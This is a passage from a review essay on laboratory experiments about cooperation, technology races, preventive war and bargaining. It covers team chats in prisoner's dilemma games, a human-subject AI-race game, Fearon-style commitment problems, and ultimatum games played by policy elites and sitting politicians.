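Cooper and Kagel kept the teams' chats, and graduate students coded them for strategies and reasons. In the first game, 55% of the teams planned to defect throughout, most often citing distrust of the other team. One player wrote, "You know they'll pick D [defect], so let's get 75 instead of 5." Others wanted the 175 points and gave no thought to later rounds. In Kagel and McGee's ten-round games, 22 of the 24 teams that opened the first game with defection did so mainly for safety. These conversations support the psychologists' explanation based on fear, although some teams were also shortsighted.

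Many teams needed several rounds or even several games of discussion before they tried cooperating. They first had to notice that mutual cooperation would earn more points, and then find a way to reach it without being able to speak to the other side. In just over half of the cases where a team began cooperating on its own initiative, it hoped to lead by example, accepting 5 points for a round or two to show the other side that it was willing. In about a quarter of cases, the team wanted to find out what sort of opponent it had. Of the 32 teams that began with a plan to defect throughout, 20 had a cooperative plan in their last game. Only 3 of the other 26 teams switched to defecting throughout.

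Even after discussion, the teams usually planned a few moves and improvised from there, rather than working out a complete strategy as a game theorist would. In about 6% of games, a team planned to cooperate at first and then defect at around round ten because it thought the game was due to end. This was a mistake, since the chance of another round was always 90%.

The chats also help explain why teams were so steady. Teams changed their move 54% of the time when they discussed only changing, but 13% of the time when they discussed both changing and staying. Both members had to agree to a change, so one doubtful member could usually prevent it. This protected cooperation from sudden temptation, but it also made mutual defection harder to escape.

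Cooper and Kagel ran four more sessions to test whether people play differently when someone else's money depends on them. One member of each pair made every decision while the other could only watch, and both received the same earnings. In the first game, both sides opened by cooperating 25% of the time when players had silent partners, compared with 26% for individuals and 16% for full teams in matching sessions. By the last game common to all the sessions, the rates were 56%, 44% and 68%. Players with silent partners did not differ significantly from individuals in these rates, and they were no steadier.

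Sharing the money therefore explains little of what teams do, and most of the difference seems to come from talking and deciding together. This is compatible with the Southampton result, where group members chose alone and still competed more if they were accountable, because those students expected to face their teammates. The silent partners could not comment on a decision or question the decider afterward.

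Another possibility is that a team of two is more likely than one person to include somebody who sees the case for cooperation. Cooper and Kagel calculated how often teams would open with cooperation if one such member were enough to make the team cooperate. Teams at first opened with cooperation less often than this benchmark, and later reached only the lower end of its range. Distrust held them back at first, but they then learned faster than the calculation can explain.

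### Why psychologists and economists found different things

The two sets of experiments had similar results for beginners. A typical psychology experiment has one series of rounds against a single opponent, so it ends before groups get the practice that changed Cooper and Kagel's teams. Opponents in the economists' experiments could also retaliate over many rounds, and the 2003 review found a smaller gap between groups and individuals when opponents reciprocate.

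Group size is less likely to be the explanation. *Individual versus group choices of repeated game strategies* (Cason and Mui, 2019) compared individuals with teams of three. Cooper and Kagel report that both cooperated 80–90% of the time in the version of the experiment where every move was carried out as intended. Cooperating carried little risk, because the payoffs were so favorable that opening with cooperation was worthwhile for anyone who saw more than a 5% chance of a cooperative partner.

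The findings on communication are harder to reconcile. In the 2003 review, free conversation was associated with a wider gap between groups and individuals. But Kagel (2018), in *Cooperation through communication*, let opponents talk without restriction in repeated games with a known end, and both teams and individuals cooperated 95–100% of the time in the opening round. The players talked mostly about how much more they could earn by cooperating and hardly at all about punishment. When someone did defect early, the injured side usually had to be compensated before cooperation resumed. Repetition may explain the contrast, since a team that breaks its word in the first of several rounds must face the other side again. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because no experiment described here varies both talk and repetition for groups.

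Governments have experience of dealing with one another, so in that respect they are more like the teams in Cooper and Kagel's later games than those in the early ones. But the teams met a new opponent in each ten-round game, while two rival governments keep facing each other. The teams rarely left mutual defection once they were in it, so rivals that begin by distrusting each other could stay there for a long time.

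### Mistaken moves

Players in most of these experiments could see what the other side had chosen, but a government may see an apparent violation without knowing whether anyone ordered it. Reinders Folmer and colleagues studied this problem with 294 students in Amsterdam. Some played for themselves, and others believed they represented their university against another.

In each of 35 rounds, a player received ten coins and decided how many to give away. Each coin was worth twice as much to the recipient. The opponent was really a computer, which gave six coins at first and then copied the participant's previous gift. In half the conditions, the computer also removed three coins from one side's gift every fourth round, alternating between the sides. Participants knew such errors could happen, and learned when one had reduced their own gift, but not when one had reduced the gift they received.

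| Average coins given, rounds 2–35 | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 6.13 | 5.81 |
| Representatives | 6.15 | 4.96 |

Representatives gave about one coin less than individuals in the first round, but they soon caught up when there were no errors. Errors significantly reduced giving only among representatives. The evidence that errors harmed representatives more than individuals over the whole game is borderline (p = 0.058). It is clearer in the rounds just after the computer had reduced the opponent's gift, when representatives gave 4.29 coins and individuals gave 5.39. The two groups did not reliably differ in how they responded to errors in their own gifts, so an unwillingness to make amends does not seem to be the main problem.

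Reinders Folmer and colleagues argue that representatives coped worse with errors than individuals did because they trusted the opponent less. Representatives rated the opponent as less kind and generous than individuals did, and people with a low opinion of the opponent coped worse with errors. The students gave these ratings after the game, so a game that went badly could have caused the low opinion. But representatives also gave lower ratings when there were no errors, even though they had cooperated as much as individuals. This suggests they were more suspicious to begin with.

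Cason and Mui found no such weakness in groups. In their main experiment, random events could reverse an intended move, and players chose from a long list of strategies for the repeated game. Groups chose forgiving strategies and tit for tat more often than individuals did. Always defecting was still the most popular strategy for both, and overall cooperation was similar.

Several differences could explain this. The errors Cason and Mui introduced could turn defection into cooperation or cooperation into defection, whereas the Amsterdam errors always made a player look less generous. Cason and Mui's groups could also discuss a strategy that allowed for mistakes, while each Amsterdam representative had to judge a disappointing gift alone. If discussion explains the difference, negotiators would do better to decide how they will treat a suspected violation before one occurs. Pinter and colleagues'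 work suggests that it could also help to give representatives enough freedom that they need not fear punishment from their own side for being generous.

### Group discussion and hawkish judgments

The Amsterdam representatives were quick to assume bad intentions, and foreign policy advisers can make the same mistake. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) report three large group experiments on biases that can push decisions toward conflict. The first is the intentionality bias, the tendency to see another side's harmful act as deliberate when it might have been an accident. The second is reactive devaluation, or thinking less of a proposal because a rival made it. The third is a greater willingness to gamble when facing losses, as when a leader escalates a failing war to try to recover earlier losses.

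Group discussion may not correct these errors, even though somebody in the room could point them out. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Carly Wayne, who worked on the experiments, said that the results challenge the idea of groups as a cure for bad decisions, and that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction. Joshua Kertzer applied this to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had gone worse than Vladimir Putin expected. Kertzer thought Putin might respond by taking greater military risks, and that group deliberation would probably not reduce the danger.

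These experiments show what happens to judgments inside one group, whereas psychologists measure the discontinuity effect in games where two groups play against each other for money. A group can therefore be no more biased than its members in assessing a proposal and still compete harder than they would alone, because its members distrust the other group or have to answer to their own.

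## Races and shifting power in the laboratory

In most of the games described so far, every round starts from the same position, so a player who defects gains points but is no stronger in the next round. In a technology race, each step brings one side closer to a prize, and the side that gets ahead may be able to dictate terms later. Researchers have built both the race for a prize and the shift in power into experiments. Their participants were students and people recruited online, not policy elites, so the results show how ordinary people respond to these incentives.

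### Safe and unsafe steps in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race was nine rounds long. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

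Players also earned a little in every round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. When only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6.

Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

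The table gives the points a player could expect from a nine-round race under three patterns of play. The last column shows how often people actually chose Unsafe, on average, after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a player who is always Safe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
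| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so there is hardly a dilemma. At higher maximum risks, two players who always choose Unsafe both do very badly. But a player can beat someone who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, so each is tempted to do it.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But players chose Unsafe equally often at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict how they raced.

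The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Unsafe choices were more common in this version, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.049 against each of the others). However, these participants played later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk. So even a ninefold increase in the maximum risk had at most a modest effect.

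### What predicted an Unsafe choice

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han explored what else might explain the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. The strongest predictor was the opponent's previous move. In the two fullest models, an opponent's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time. This resembles conditional cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

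The evidence for this reaction is weaker (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of model, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe choices than others. Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs in which both players leaned toward Unsafe anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as the causal effect of one round's move on the next.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from one situation, in which both players had just chosen Safe. Players who were further behind were then more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was significant in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) and not in the other, which left out each player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead more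 likely to choose Unsafe again. The simpler models, which average over these situations, show no sign that players who were behind took more risks.

Many people in the experiment kept taking risks when a cautious strategy was available. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that, at a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium among them was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Two players following that strategy would never choose Unsafe, but the actual players chose it more than half the time. The experiment cannot show that competition itself made people reckless, because every participant had a rival and a prize to win.

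The risk in this race was also private, because a setback cost only the winner's own earnings. Many people who worry about an AI race fear accidents that would harm everyone. It is hard to guess how a shared risk would have changed the results. Players would have a reason to want their rival to be careful too, and perhaps to slow down together. But a player whose rival was already taking risks would be in danger anyway, and might see less point in being careful alone.

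### Adding weapons to the race

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021) let players attack a rival, which was not possible in the AI race. Two players earned money over many rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could pay to strike the other, which destroyed nearly all of the victim's future earnings and any ability to strike back.

In an earlier version of the paper, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report that a balance of power helped keep the peace. Trade that benefited both players made confrontation less likely, but did not necessarily stop them from wasting money on an arms race. Deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's weapons, perhaps because attackers could not be sure they were ahead. This counts against the common view that openness makes rivals safer. In this game, however, players who knew they were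 ahead also knew they could strike safely, which is not true of every technology.

### Why a weakening side may fight now

In a game like that, a player might strike for fear of being struck first. A side that is losing ground may also attack a rival that poses no immediate threat, because it expects worse terms once the rival is stronger. Political scientists call this a preventive war. One of them, James Fearon, set out a formal version of the argument in 1995, and Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) turned it into a short game in *Preventive Wars*.

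A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens now and another 10 later. Each time, the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player either accepts it or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens and ends the game. The winner takes all 20 tokens, including any the players have already divided. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight now but only a 30% chance later.

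Suppose the declining player waits. A fight later would be worth

0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 token.

A declining player who has already accepted a good first offer would not give it up for that, so the rising player can safely keep all of the second 10 tokens. The most that the declining player can hope for by staying at peace is therefore the first 10. Fighting now is worth

0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens.

The declining player fights, and the rising player can expect to lose a token (0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1).

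Both players would prefer a deal that gave the declining player 12 tokens and the rising player 8. The rising player would have to hand over 10 tokens now and 2 later, but by then would be the stronger side and have no selfish reason to hand over the last 2. This is a commitment problem, in which a player cannot make a believable promise because they will later have the power and the incentive to break it. The players fight because nobody can enforce the promise, even though neither has misjudged the other and both know that fighting is wasteful.

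### How often people fought, and what reduced it

Abbink and colleagues had 470 students in Nanjing play this game and six variations on it. Each student played 20 rounds of one version, with a new randomly chosen partner each round except where noted in the table. "Fought at once" means the declining player rejected the first offer.

| Version | Value of fighting at once | Selfish players should fight | Fought at once |
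|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | Always | 57% |
| Smaller power shift (70% chance of winning now) | 9 | Never | 41% |
| Rising player's later offer is binding | 11 | Never | 44% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | Always | 29% |
| Same partner and roles for all 20 rounds | 11 | Always | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | 7 | Never | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | 15 | Always | 72% |

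The smaller power shift, the binding offers and the higher cost of fighting all reduced conflict, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that conflict will occur either always or never, depending on the conditions, and the students were never close to either extreme overall. Many avoided a war that should have been inevitable, and many fought when they had good reason not to.

The players seemed to understand the problem. In the basic game, more than half of the rising players' first offers were for all 10 tokens, the most they could give. After the balance of power shifted, they offered less than half a token on average. Rising players could also announce what they planned to offer later, but these announcements had no detectable effect on declining players.

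When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, declining players in the basic game fought 47% of the time. Those who accepted may have preferred a certain 10 to a gamble worth 11 on average, or may have thought that half of the 20 tokens was a fair share. When fighting cost only 1 token, which raised its average value to 15, 65% fought after the same offer.

Binding offers helped less than they should have, partly because rising players often offered too little. An offer totaling 11 tokens would have matched the value of fighting, but 42% of offers were lower. Declining players fought 60% of the time when the total was below 11 and 32% of the time when it was at least 11. Making promises enforceable therefore does not guarantee peace, since the stronger side must also promise enough.

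Conversation reduced fighting by about half, although nothing the players said was binding. They often settled on one of two equal divisions, either 5 tokens at each stage or all 10 at the first. The first division requires trust, because the rising player still has to hand over 5 tokens after becoming the stronger side. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66% of the time without conversation and 31% of the time with it. Much as in the prisoner's dilemma, talking reduced conflict far more than it should among selfish players.

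The result for fixed partners is harder to apply to governments. In that version, the declining player regained the 80% chance of winning at the start of every round and could punish a rising player who had been stingy in the previous round. A country that has fallen behind cannot count on recovering its old position, so it may not get another chance to punish a broken promise.

High costs had the most striking effect over time. When fighting cost each player 9 tokens, it almost disappeared in the later rounds, as rising players learned to offer all 10 tokens at the start. Abbink and colleagues note the uncomfortable implication that more destructive weapons could make preventive war less likely, but they add that an experiment in which students risk a few yuan cannot tell us much about a war that might kill hundreds of millions.

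Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, registered an experiment in which closer economic ties make both sides richer but also speed up the shift in power. They predict that moderate integration will lead to preventive war because sanctions will be too weak to restrain the rising side. With high integration, they expect the threat of severe sanctions to prevent war.

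### When a longer future makes conflict more likely

A higher chance of another round makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can have the opposite effect when power is shifting. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested this with 72 students, using a version of Fearon's model.

In each period, one player proposed how to divide a dollar. The other could accept the offer or fight for permanent control of the money, at a cost of 20 cents to each player. The responder had a 70% chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 30% chance from then on. The game had a 30% chance of continuing after each period in one version and a 70% chance in the other.

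In the longer game, fighting at once is worth $2.13 on average to the responder, because the winner also collects a dollar in every later period. Accepting is worth only $1.56 even if the proposer offers the whole first dollar, since a selfish proposer will take 76 cents of each later dollar. The responder should therefore reject any first offer. In the shorter game, fighting at once is worth 80 cents, and the later periods, when the responder is weak, may never come, so the responder should accept any first offer of 73 cents or more.

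Students played everyone in their session once, then played them all a second time. The table shows how often responders rejected the first offer.

| | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 70 cents, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of at least 70 cents, second time through | 35% | 61% |

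Across all offers, responders were at first no more likely to reject when the game was likely to continue, and the later difference is only suggestive (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The effect is clearer for generous offers, which responders should accept in the shorter game and reject in the longer one. By the second time through, responders were much more likely to reject these offers when the game was likely to continue (p < 0.01).

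Responders in the shorter game rejected offers at a high rate, although the theory predicts that the players would reach a deal. Many of these rejections could have been good decisions, because proposers offered only 63 cents on average the second time through, less than the 73 that a selfish responder would need.

Tingley's result is consistent with the earlier experiments on repetition. A longer future raises the value of a good relationship if the balance of power stays the same, but if one side is about to gain a lasting advantage, it also leaves the other side vulnerable for longer. Expecting to deal with each other for decades may therefore make it easier or harder for two governments to keep an agreement, depending on whether they expect one of them to pull ahead.

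### Private information and emotion

Commitment problems are one of two main explanations for why rational states might fight a war that leaves both worse off. The other is private information. A state may know more than its rival about its own strength or resolve, and it has reason to exaggerate both. The two sides can then fail to find a deal that each would have accepted if they had known the truth.

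In Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference to how often conflict occurred. If this holds outside the laboratory, better intelligence about a rival's present strength will do little to reassure a government that fears what the rival will do later. The finding is less relevant to rivals whose relative power is stable, where uncertainty about strength or resolve could still cause a war. The laboratory might also understate the effect of a commitment problem, because a student who trusts a stranger's promise over a few dollars might not do so with lives at risk.

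These explanations assume that people look ahead and reason backward from what they expect. In *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017) tested whether strong emotion gets in the way. They measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, while participants reacted to changes in bargaining power. As the theory predicts, participants rejected offers when they expected their opponent to grow stronger. But arousal interfered with this strategic thinking, and Renshon and colleagues concluded that emotionally aroused people are less prone to commitment problems. In a second experiment, they found that imitating the way institutions can make promises more believable helped.

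Emotion might sometimes prevent a war, which is surprising because people often blame wars on hot tempers. Skin conductance measures how aroused someone is but not whether the person is angry, afraid or excited, and these feelings could have different effects in a real crisis. Still, if experienced negotiators stay calm and think further ahead than students do, they may also be quicker to see the case for fighting early. Tingley similarly suggested in 2011 that policy elites who are used to shifting power might reach the predicted behavior sooner, which in that game meant turning down every first offer when players faced a long future.

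## Officials and legislators in bargaining games

Tingley's suggestion about policy elites reflects a common belief that experience makes people bargain more like the selfish players in the theory. The ultimatum game is a simple test of this belief. One player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. If the belief is right, officials should accept lower offers than students.

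Ultimatum game experiments with ordinary players provide the baseline. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the sum and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected offers less often when the sum was larger or their share of it was higher.

### Elites and students divide $100

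The 102 elites in LeVeck and colleagues' experiment included former members of the US House of Representatives and people who had worked at the State Department and the Treasury. They were 51 years old on average, with 21 years of experience. Each made one offer as proposer and, as responder, stated a demand, the lowest offer they would accept. If the offer was at least as large as the demand, the two players split the $100 as proposed. Otherwise, neither got anything. (This condition is reversed in the published article but correct in the instructions reproduced in its *Supplementary Information Appendix*.) Both the elites and the 132 students knew that they were playing members of their own group.

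A high demand cannot earn a responder more money, because the responder receives whatever the proposer offered. A responder who lowers a demand from $30 to $20 still receives $40 if the offer is $40, but receives $25 instead of nothing if the offer is $25. A selfish responder who understands the rules should therefore demand almost nothing.

Elites demanded a minimum of $31 on average, compared with $25 for students (p = 0.008). Elites also offered more, $43 compared with $39 (p = 0.04). The conclusion that elites are more likely to reject low offers rests on the minimums participants stated. Participants also accepted or rejected one specific offer, but LeVeck and colleagues used that step only to get them thinking and left it out of the analysis.

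### Patience and strategic reasoning

LeVeck and colleagues expected two traits to make elites demand less, one of which was patience. Because the bargaining prize would arrive later, a patient person had more to lose by missing a deal. The researchers measured patience by having participants make 20 choices between $100 in 30 days and a larger amount, from $100.17 to $123.07, in 60 days.

The other trait was strategic reasoning, which the researchers measured with a guessing game. Six people each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a given multiple of the group's average wins. Suppose the multiple is two-thirds. Random picks average 50, so someone who expects them should guess about 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that far should guess 22. Each further step lowers the guess, and in equilibrium everyone picks 0. Participants played six versions with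 different multiples, and the researchers classified them by the number of steps that best fit most of their guesses.

The game is an imperfect test of ability, since even a brilliant player should stop after one step of reasoning if everyone else is guessing at random. Still, researchers have used it to predict other choices, including preferences about treaty design.

| | Elites | Students | Online workers |
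|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $43 | $39 | $43 |
| Average demand | $31 | $25 | $27 |
| Patient choices, out of 20 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Seemed to guess at random | 22% | 53% | 52% |
| Reasoned one step ahead | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| Reasoned two steps ahead | 18% | 7% | 3% |

Elites were clearly more patient and more strategic than students, but in the combined sample both traits were associated with lower demands. People who reasoned two steps ahead demanded about $10 less than those who seemed to guess at random. Among elites alone, the estimates for reasoning point the same way but are not statistically significant. Adjusting for both traits therefore widens the gap in demands between elites and students from about $6 to about $11, instead of explaining it.

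### Does experience explain the higher demands?

Elites with more years in their field demanded more and offered more, so LeVeck and colleagues proposed experience as the explanation. Experience could have this effect through learning. Proposers who don't know what others will accept tend to offer close to half, to be safe, so responders who demand a lot seldom lose a deal, and other people may copy them. Experience could also work through selection, if people who settle for too little do badly and leave the profession.

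Laboratory experiments provide some evidence of learning. Cooper and Dutcher's *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with different partners. As responders gained experience, they became more likely to accept high offers and to reject low ones, so their responses to low offers moved further from the selfish prediction.

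The elites' experience is hard to separate from their age because the two were highly correlated (r = 0.84). Adjusting for age removes the gap in demands between elites and students, and in one analysis reverses it. However, this adjustment is not very informative because almost no students were as old as the elites.

The 1,007 online workers provide a partial check on whether aging alone raises demands, because they varied in age but mostly had no background in economic policy or business strategy. LeVeck and colleagues' estimates imply that a 60-year-old elite would demand about $13 more than a 35-year-old elite, compared with about $2 more among online workers. The smaller effect is also statistically significant, so age may matter a little for everyone.

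This means aging is unlikely to explain most of the pattern, but it does not show that experience is the cause. Older elites also differ from younger ones in seniority and generation, and the researchers did not follow anyone over a career. LeVeck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show a causal effect.

High income is another possible explanation. Of the 92 elites who gave their income, 62 earned at least $200,000 a year, so losing part of $100 may have meant little to them. Income was not significantly associated with demands after adjustment for age, but this is a weak test because the sample had so few poorer elites. The small stakes still make it hard to apply the results to governments.

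### When a generous offer is the selfish choice

A selfish proposer who expects tough responders should offer more, so elites' higher offers do not show that they were kinder than students. Suppose the least each responder will accept is $10, $30 or $50, in the made-up proportions below. The average minimum is $25 in the lenient group and $31 in the demanding group, the same as among the real students and elites.

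| | Lenient group | Demanding group |
|---|---|---|
| Responders whose minimum is $10 | 40% | 35% |
| Responders whose minimum is $30 | 45% | 25% |
| Responders whose minimum is $50 | 15% | 40% |
| **Proposer's expected earnings from offering $10** | $36.00 | $31.50 |
| **From offering $30** | $59.50 | $42.00 |
| **From offering $50** | $50.00 | $50.00 |

In the demanding group, 60% of responders accept $30. A proposer who offers $30 keeps $70 if the responder accepts, and so earns 0.6 × $70 = $42 on average. An even split guarantees the proposer $50. The best offer is therefore $30 in the lenient group and $50 in the demanding one, although the groups' average minimum acceptable offers differ by only $6.

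Raising the offer from $30 to $50 costs the proposer $20 if the responder would have accepted $30, and gains $50 if the responder would have refused it. If q is the share of responders who insist on $50, the higher offer is better when

50q > 20(1 − q), or q > 2/7.

*Social preferences across different populations*, an analysis of many earlier experiments, assumes that a proposer who knows the range of demands should offer the average, which is wrong when demands vary this much. An offer of $31 to the demanding group would earn the proposer about $41, well below $50.

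Real proposers seem to fear rejection. In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, cited in the same analysis, people gave significantly less when the recipient could not refuse. So a stronger party may become less generous if the other side would lose too much by walking away.

Fear of rejection may also explain why the online workers offered as much as elites but demanded less. LeVeck and colleagues suggest that these workers had little idea what strangers would accept, so they offered more to be safe, whereas elites had learned what other elites demand.

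### Sitting politicians and their rivals

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, studied 1,109 sitting politicians. Of these, 625 were American local, county and state politicians, who answered online. The rest were national and regional legislators in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, who took part during interviews with a researcher. Response rates ranged from 1.5% among American state legislators to 85% in the Walloon Parliament in Belgium.

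Each politician imagined dividing 1,000 euros, dollars or francs with another person, and stated an offer and a minimum demand. The money was hypothetical because paying politicians to play would be ethically questionable and in some places possibly illegal. The researchers randomly described the other person as a citizen or a fellow politician, and as a member or supporter of the participant's own party or an opposing one. The American comparison included only Democrats and Republicans, who made up 343 of the 625.

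| Other person | Average offer, out of 1,000 | Average demand, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, same party | 643 | 171 |
| Citizen, opposing party | 527 | 276 |
| Politician, same party | 505 | 294 |
| Politician, opposing party | 449 | 343 |

Overall, politicians offered their own side 8.5 percentage points more than they offered opponents, and demanded 7.5 points less. They favored their own side in all five countries. The bias was about twice as large toward citizens as toward fellow politicians, but this difference is of borderline statistical significance for offers and not significant for demands. If real, it could reflect legislators' need to work with opponents or their wish to please supporters, although the scenario told the politicians that the other person would never learn who they were.

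Sheffer and colleagues compared the politicians with published averages because they did not have ordinary citizens play the same game. People in industrialized countries typically offer 40–43% of the sum, while the politicians offered 54%. Much of the difference came from offers to citizens. The average offer to a fellow politician was 49%, according to Sheffer and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for “How Do Politicians Bargain?”* (2022). The method may explain some of the remaining gap, since Oosterbeek and colleagues found higher offers in studies that ask responders to state the minimum they would accept.

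The politicians demanded about a quarter of the sum on average, much like ordinary people, though they demanded 31% from a fellow politician. LeVeck and colleagues' elites demanded the same share from other elites. This agreement between two such different studies is reassuring, but only LeVeck and colleagues also gave the task to ordinary people. The case that elites demand more than other people therefore still depends mainly on the 98 of 102 elites in their study who stated a demand.

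Politicians offered colleagues from their own party about 21 points more than the average demand, but opponents only about 11 points more. Sheffer and colleagues suggest that politicians may be better at judging what a rival will accept, or may be more generous to allies. But an offer only slightly above the average demand will often fail, as in the worked example, so more deals between opponents would probably collapse. The margin was smaller still among the 74 German legislators, who offered opponents, including citizens, 448 on average and demanded 422 from them.

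### Fairness, spite or habit

Responders might refuse a low offer because they dislike unequal outcomes, because they want to hurt a greedy proposer, or because they have learned from bargaining not to settle for little. People drafting an agreement would satisfy a responder who dislikes inequality by making the division more equal, but that might not satisfy one who wants the other side to lose.

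Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt, in *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, measured dislike of inequality separately from the desire to punish a greedy proposer. In 2007, 116 people from around the world who had been involved in climate policy made a series of choices online. In one set, they chose between $40 each for themselves and another person, and a division of $200 that usually gave the other person more. Nobody had made them an offer, so they had no proposer to punish.

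The researchers used a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people lose satisfaction when they are behind. Someone who earns x while another person earns a larger amount y has a satisfaction of

x − α(y − x),

where α measures how much being behind bothers them. The average α was 0.37 among the climate participants and 0.09 among students in a similar study. In a $100 ultimatum game, a responder who is offered s dollars would end up 100 − 2s behind. Accepting is better than getting nothing when

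s − α(100 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s ≥ 100α/(1 + 2α).

An α of 0.37 implies a minimum acceptable offer of about $21, and an α of 0.09 implies about $8. The elites in LeVeck and colleagues' study demanded $31 and the students $25, so dislike of being behind seems too weak to explain either group's demands. The comparison is rough because the α estimates come from different people doing a different task, and only 62 of the climate participants made choices in that task that fit the model. Still, more than 60% of those whose choices fit the model throughout had an α of zero.

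The climate participants were more bothered than students by having more than the other person, averaging 0.59 on a similar scale compared with 0.36 for students. In this model, anyone above 0.5 would split $100 evenly even if the other person could not refuse. Some of the experienced negotiators' generosity may therefore be sincere, although fear of rejection would also produce high offers.

Spite or anger toward rivals could explain part of what Sheffer and colleagues found, because a politician who cared only about equal shares would set the same minimum for everyone. But a politician might also demand less from an ally because they are happy for the ally to have the money. LeVeck and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues that found no link between rejecting low offers and cooperating in other games, which is further evidence against a general concern for fairness.

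Laboratory evidence on experience suggests that people judge an offer partly by how others have treated them. Cooper and Dutcher found that a responder was less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger, and that a model based on reciprocity fit the data best. Elites who usually deal with people offering nearly half may come to see a third as an insult. Some may also have answered the question about their minimum with an opening bid, as they would at work. Oosterbeek and colleagues report that responders in general are less willing to accept an offer when researchers ask them for a minimum.

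### How the power to refuse helps and harms agreements

If a proposer believes that a responder will refuse a low offer, the responder can get a fairer deal without refusing anything. In the worked example, this belief leads a selfish proposer to offer the demanding group half of the money. But a proposer who misjudges that group and offers $30 is refused 40% of the time, and then both players get nothing.

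LeVeck and colleagues see both effects in climate talks. Experts say a common price on emissions would be the cheapest way to limit warming, but diplomats reject it as a heavy burden on developing countries that have contributed less to the problem. LeVeck and colleagues argue that insisting on equity has contributed to decades of gridlock, even though almost any accord would leave nearly all countries better off than no accord would. That insistence has also led rich countries to pay poorer ones to adapt to climate change, which brings the donors no tangible economic benefit.

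Self-interest could produce much of the same behavior. A government that rejects a climate proposal can return the next year and ask for more, while a responder in the ultimatum game has no second chance. Governments may also use fairness as a bargaining tool. *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, by Lange, Löschel and colleagues, surveyed people involved in climate policy and found that economic costs could explain which equity rules each country seemed to support. Dannenberg and colleagues concluded in *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?* (2010), the published version of their study, that national interests explain regions' different positions better than different concerns for equity do.

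Negotiators who sincerely want a fair result can still disagree about what is fair. Two people dividing $100 have an obvious equal split, and *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (2020) reports that people accept equal splits more often and faster than slightly unequal ones. Climate negotiators, however, can choose equal emissions per person, equal percentage cuts, or a division of costs according to past pollution or wealth. If each of two sides insists on a rule that gives it 55% of the gains, no division will satisfy both.

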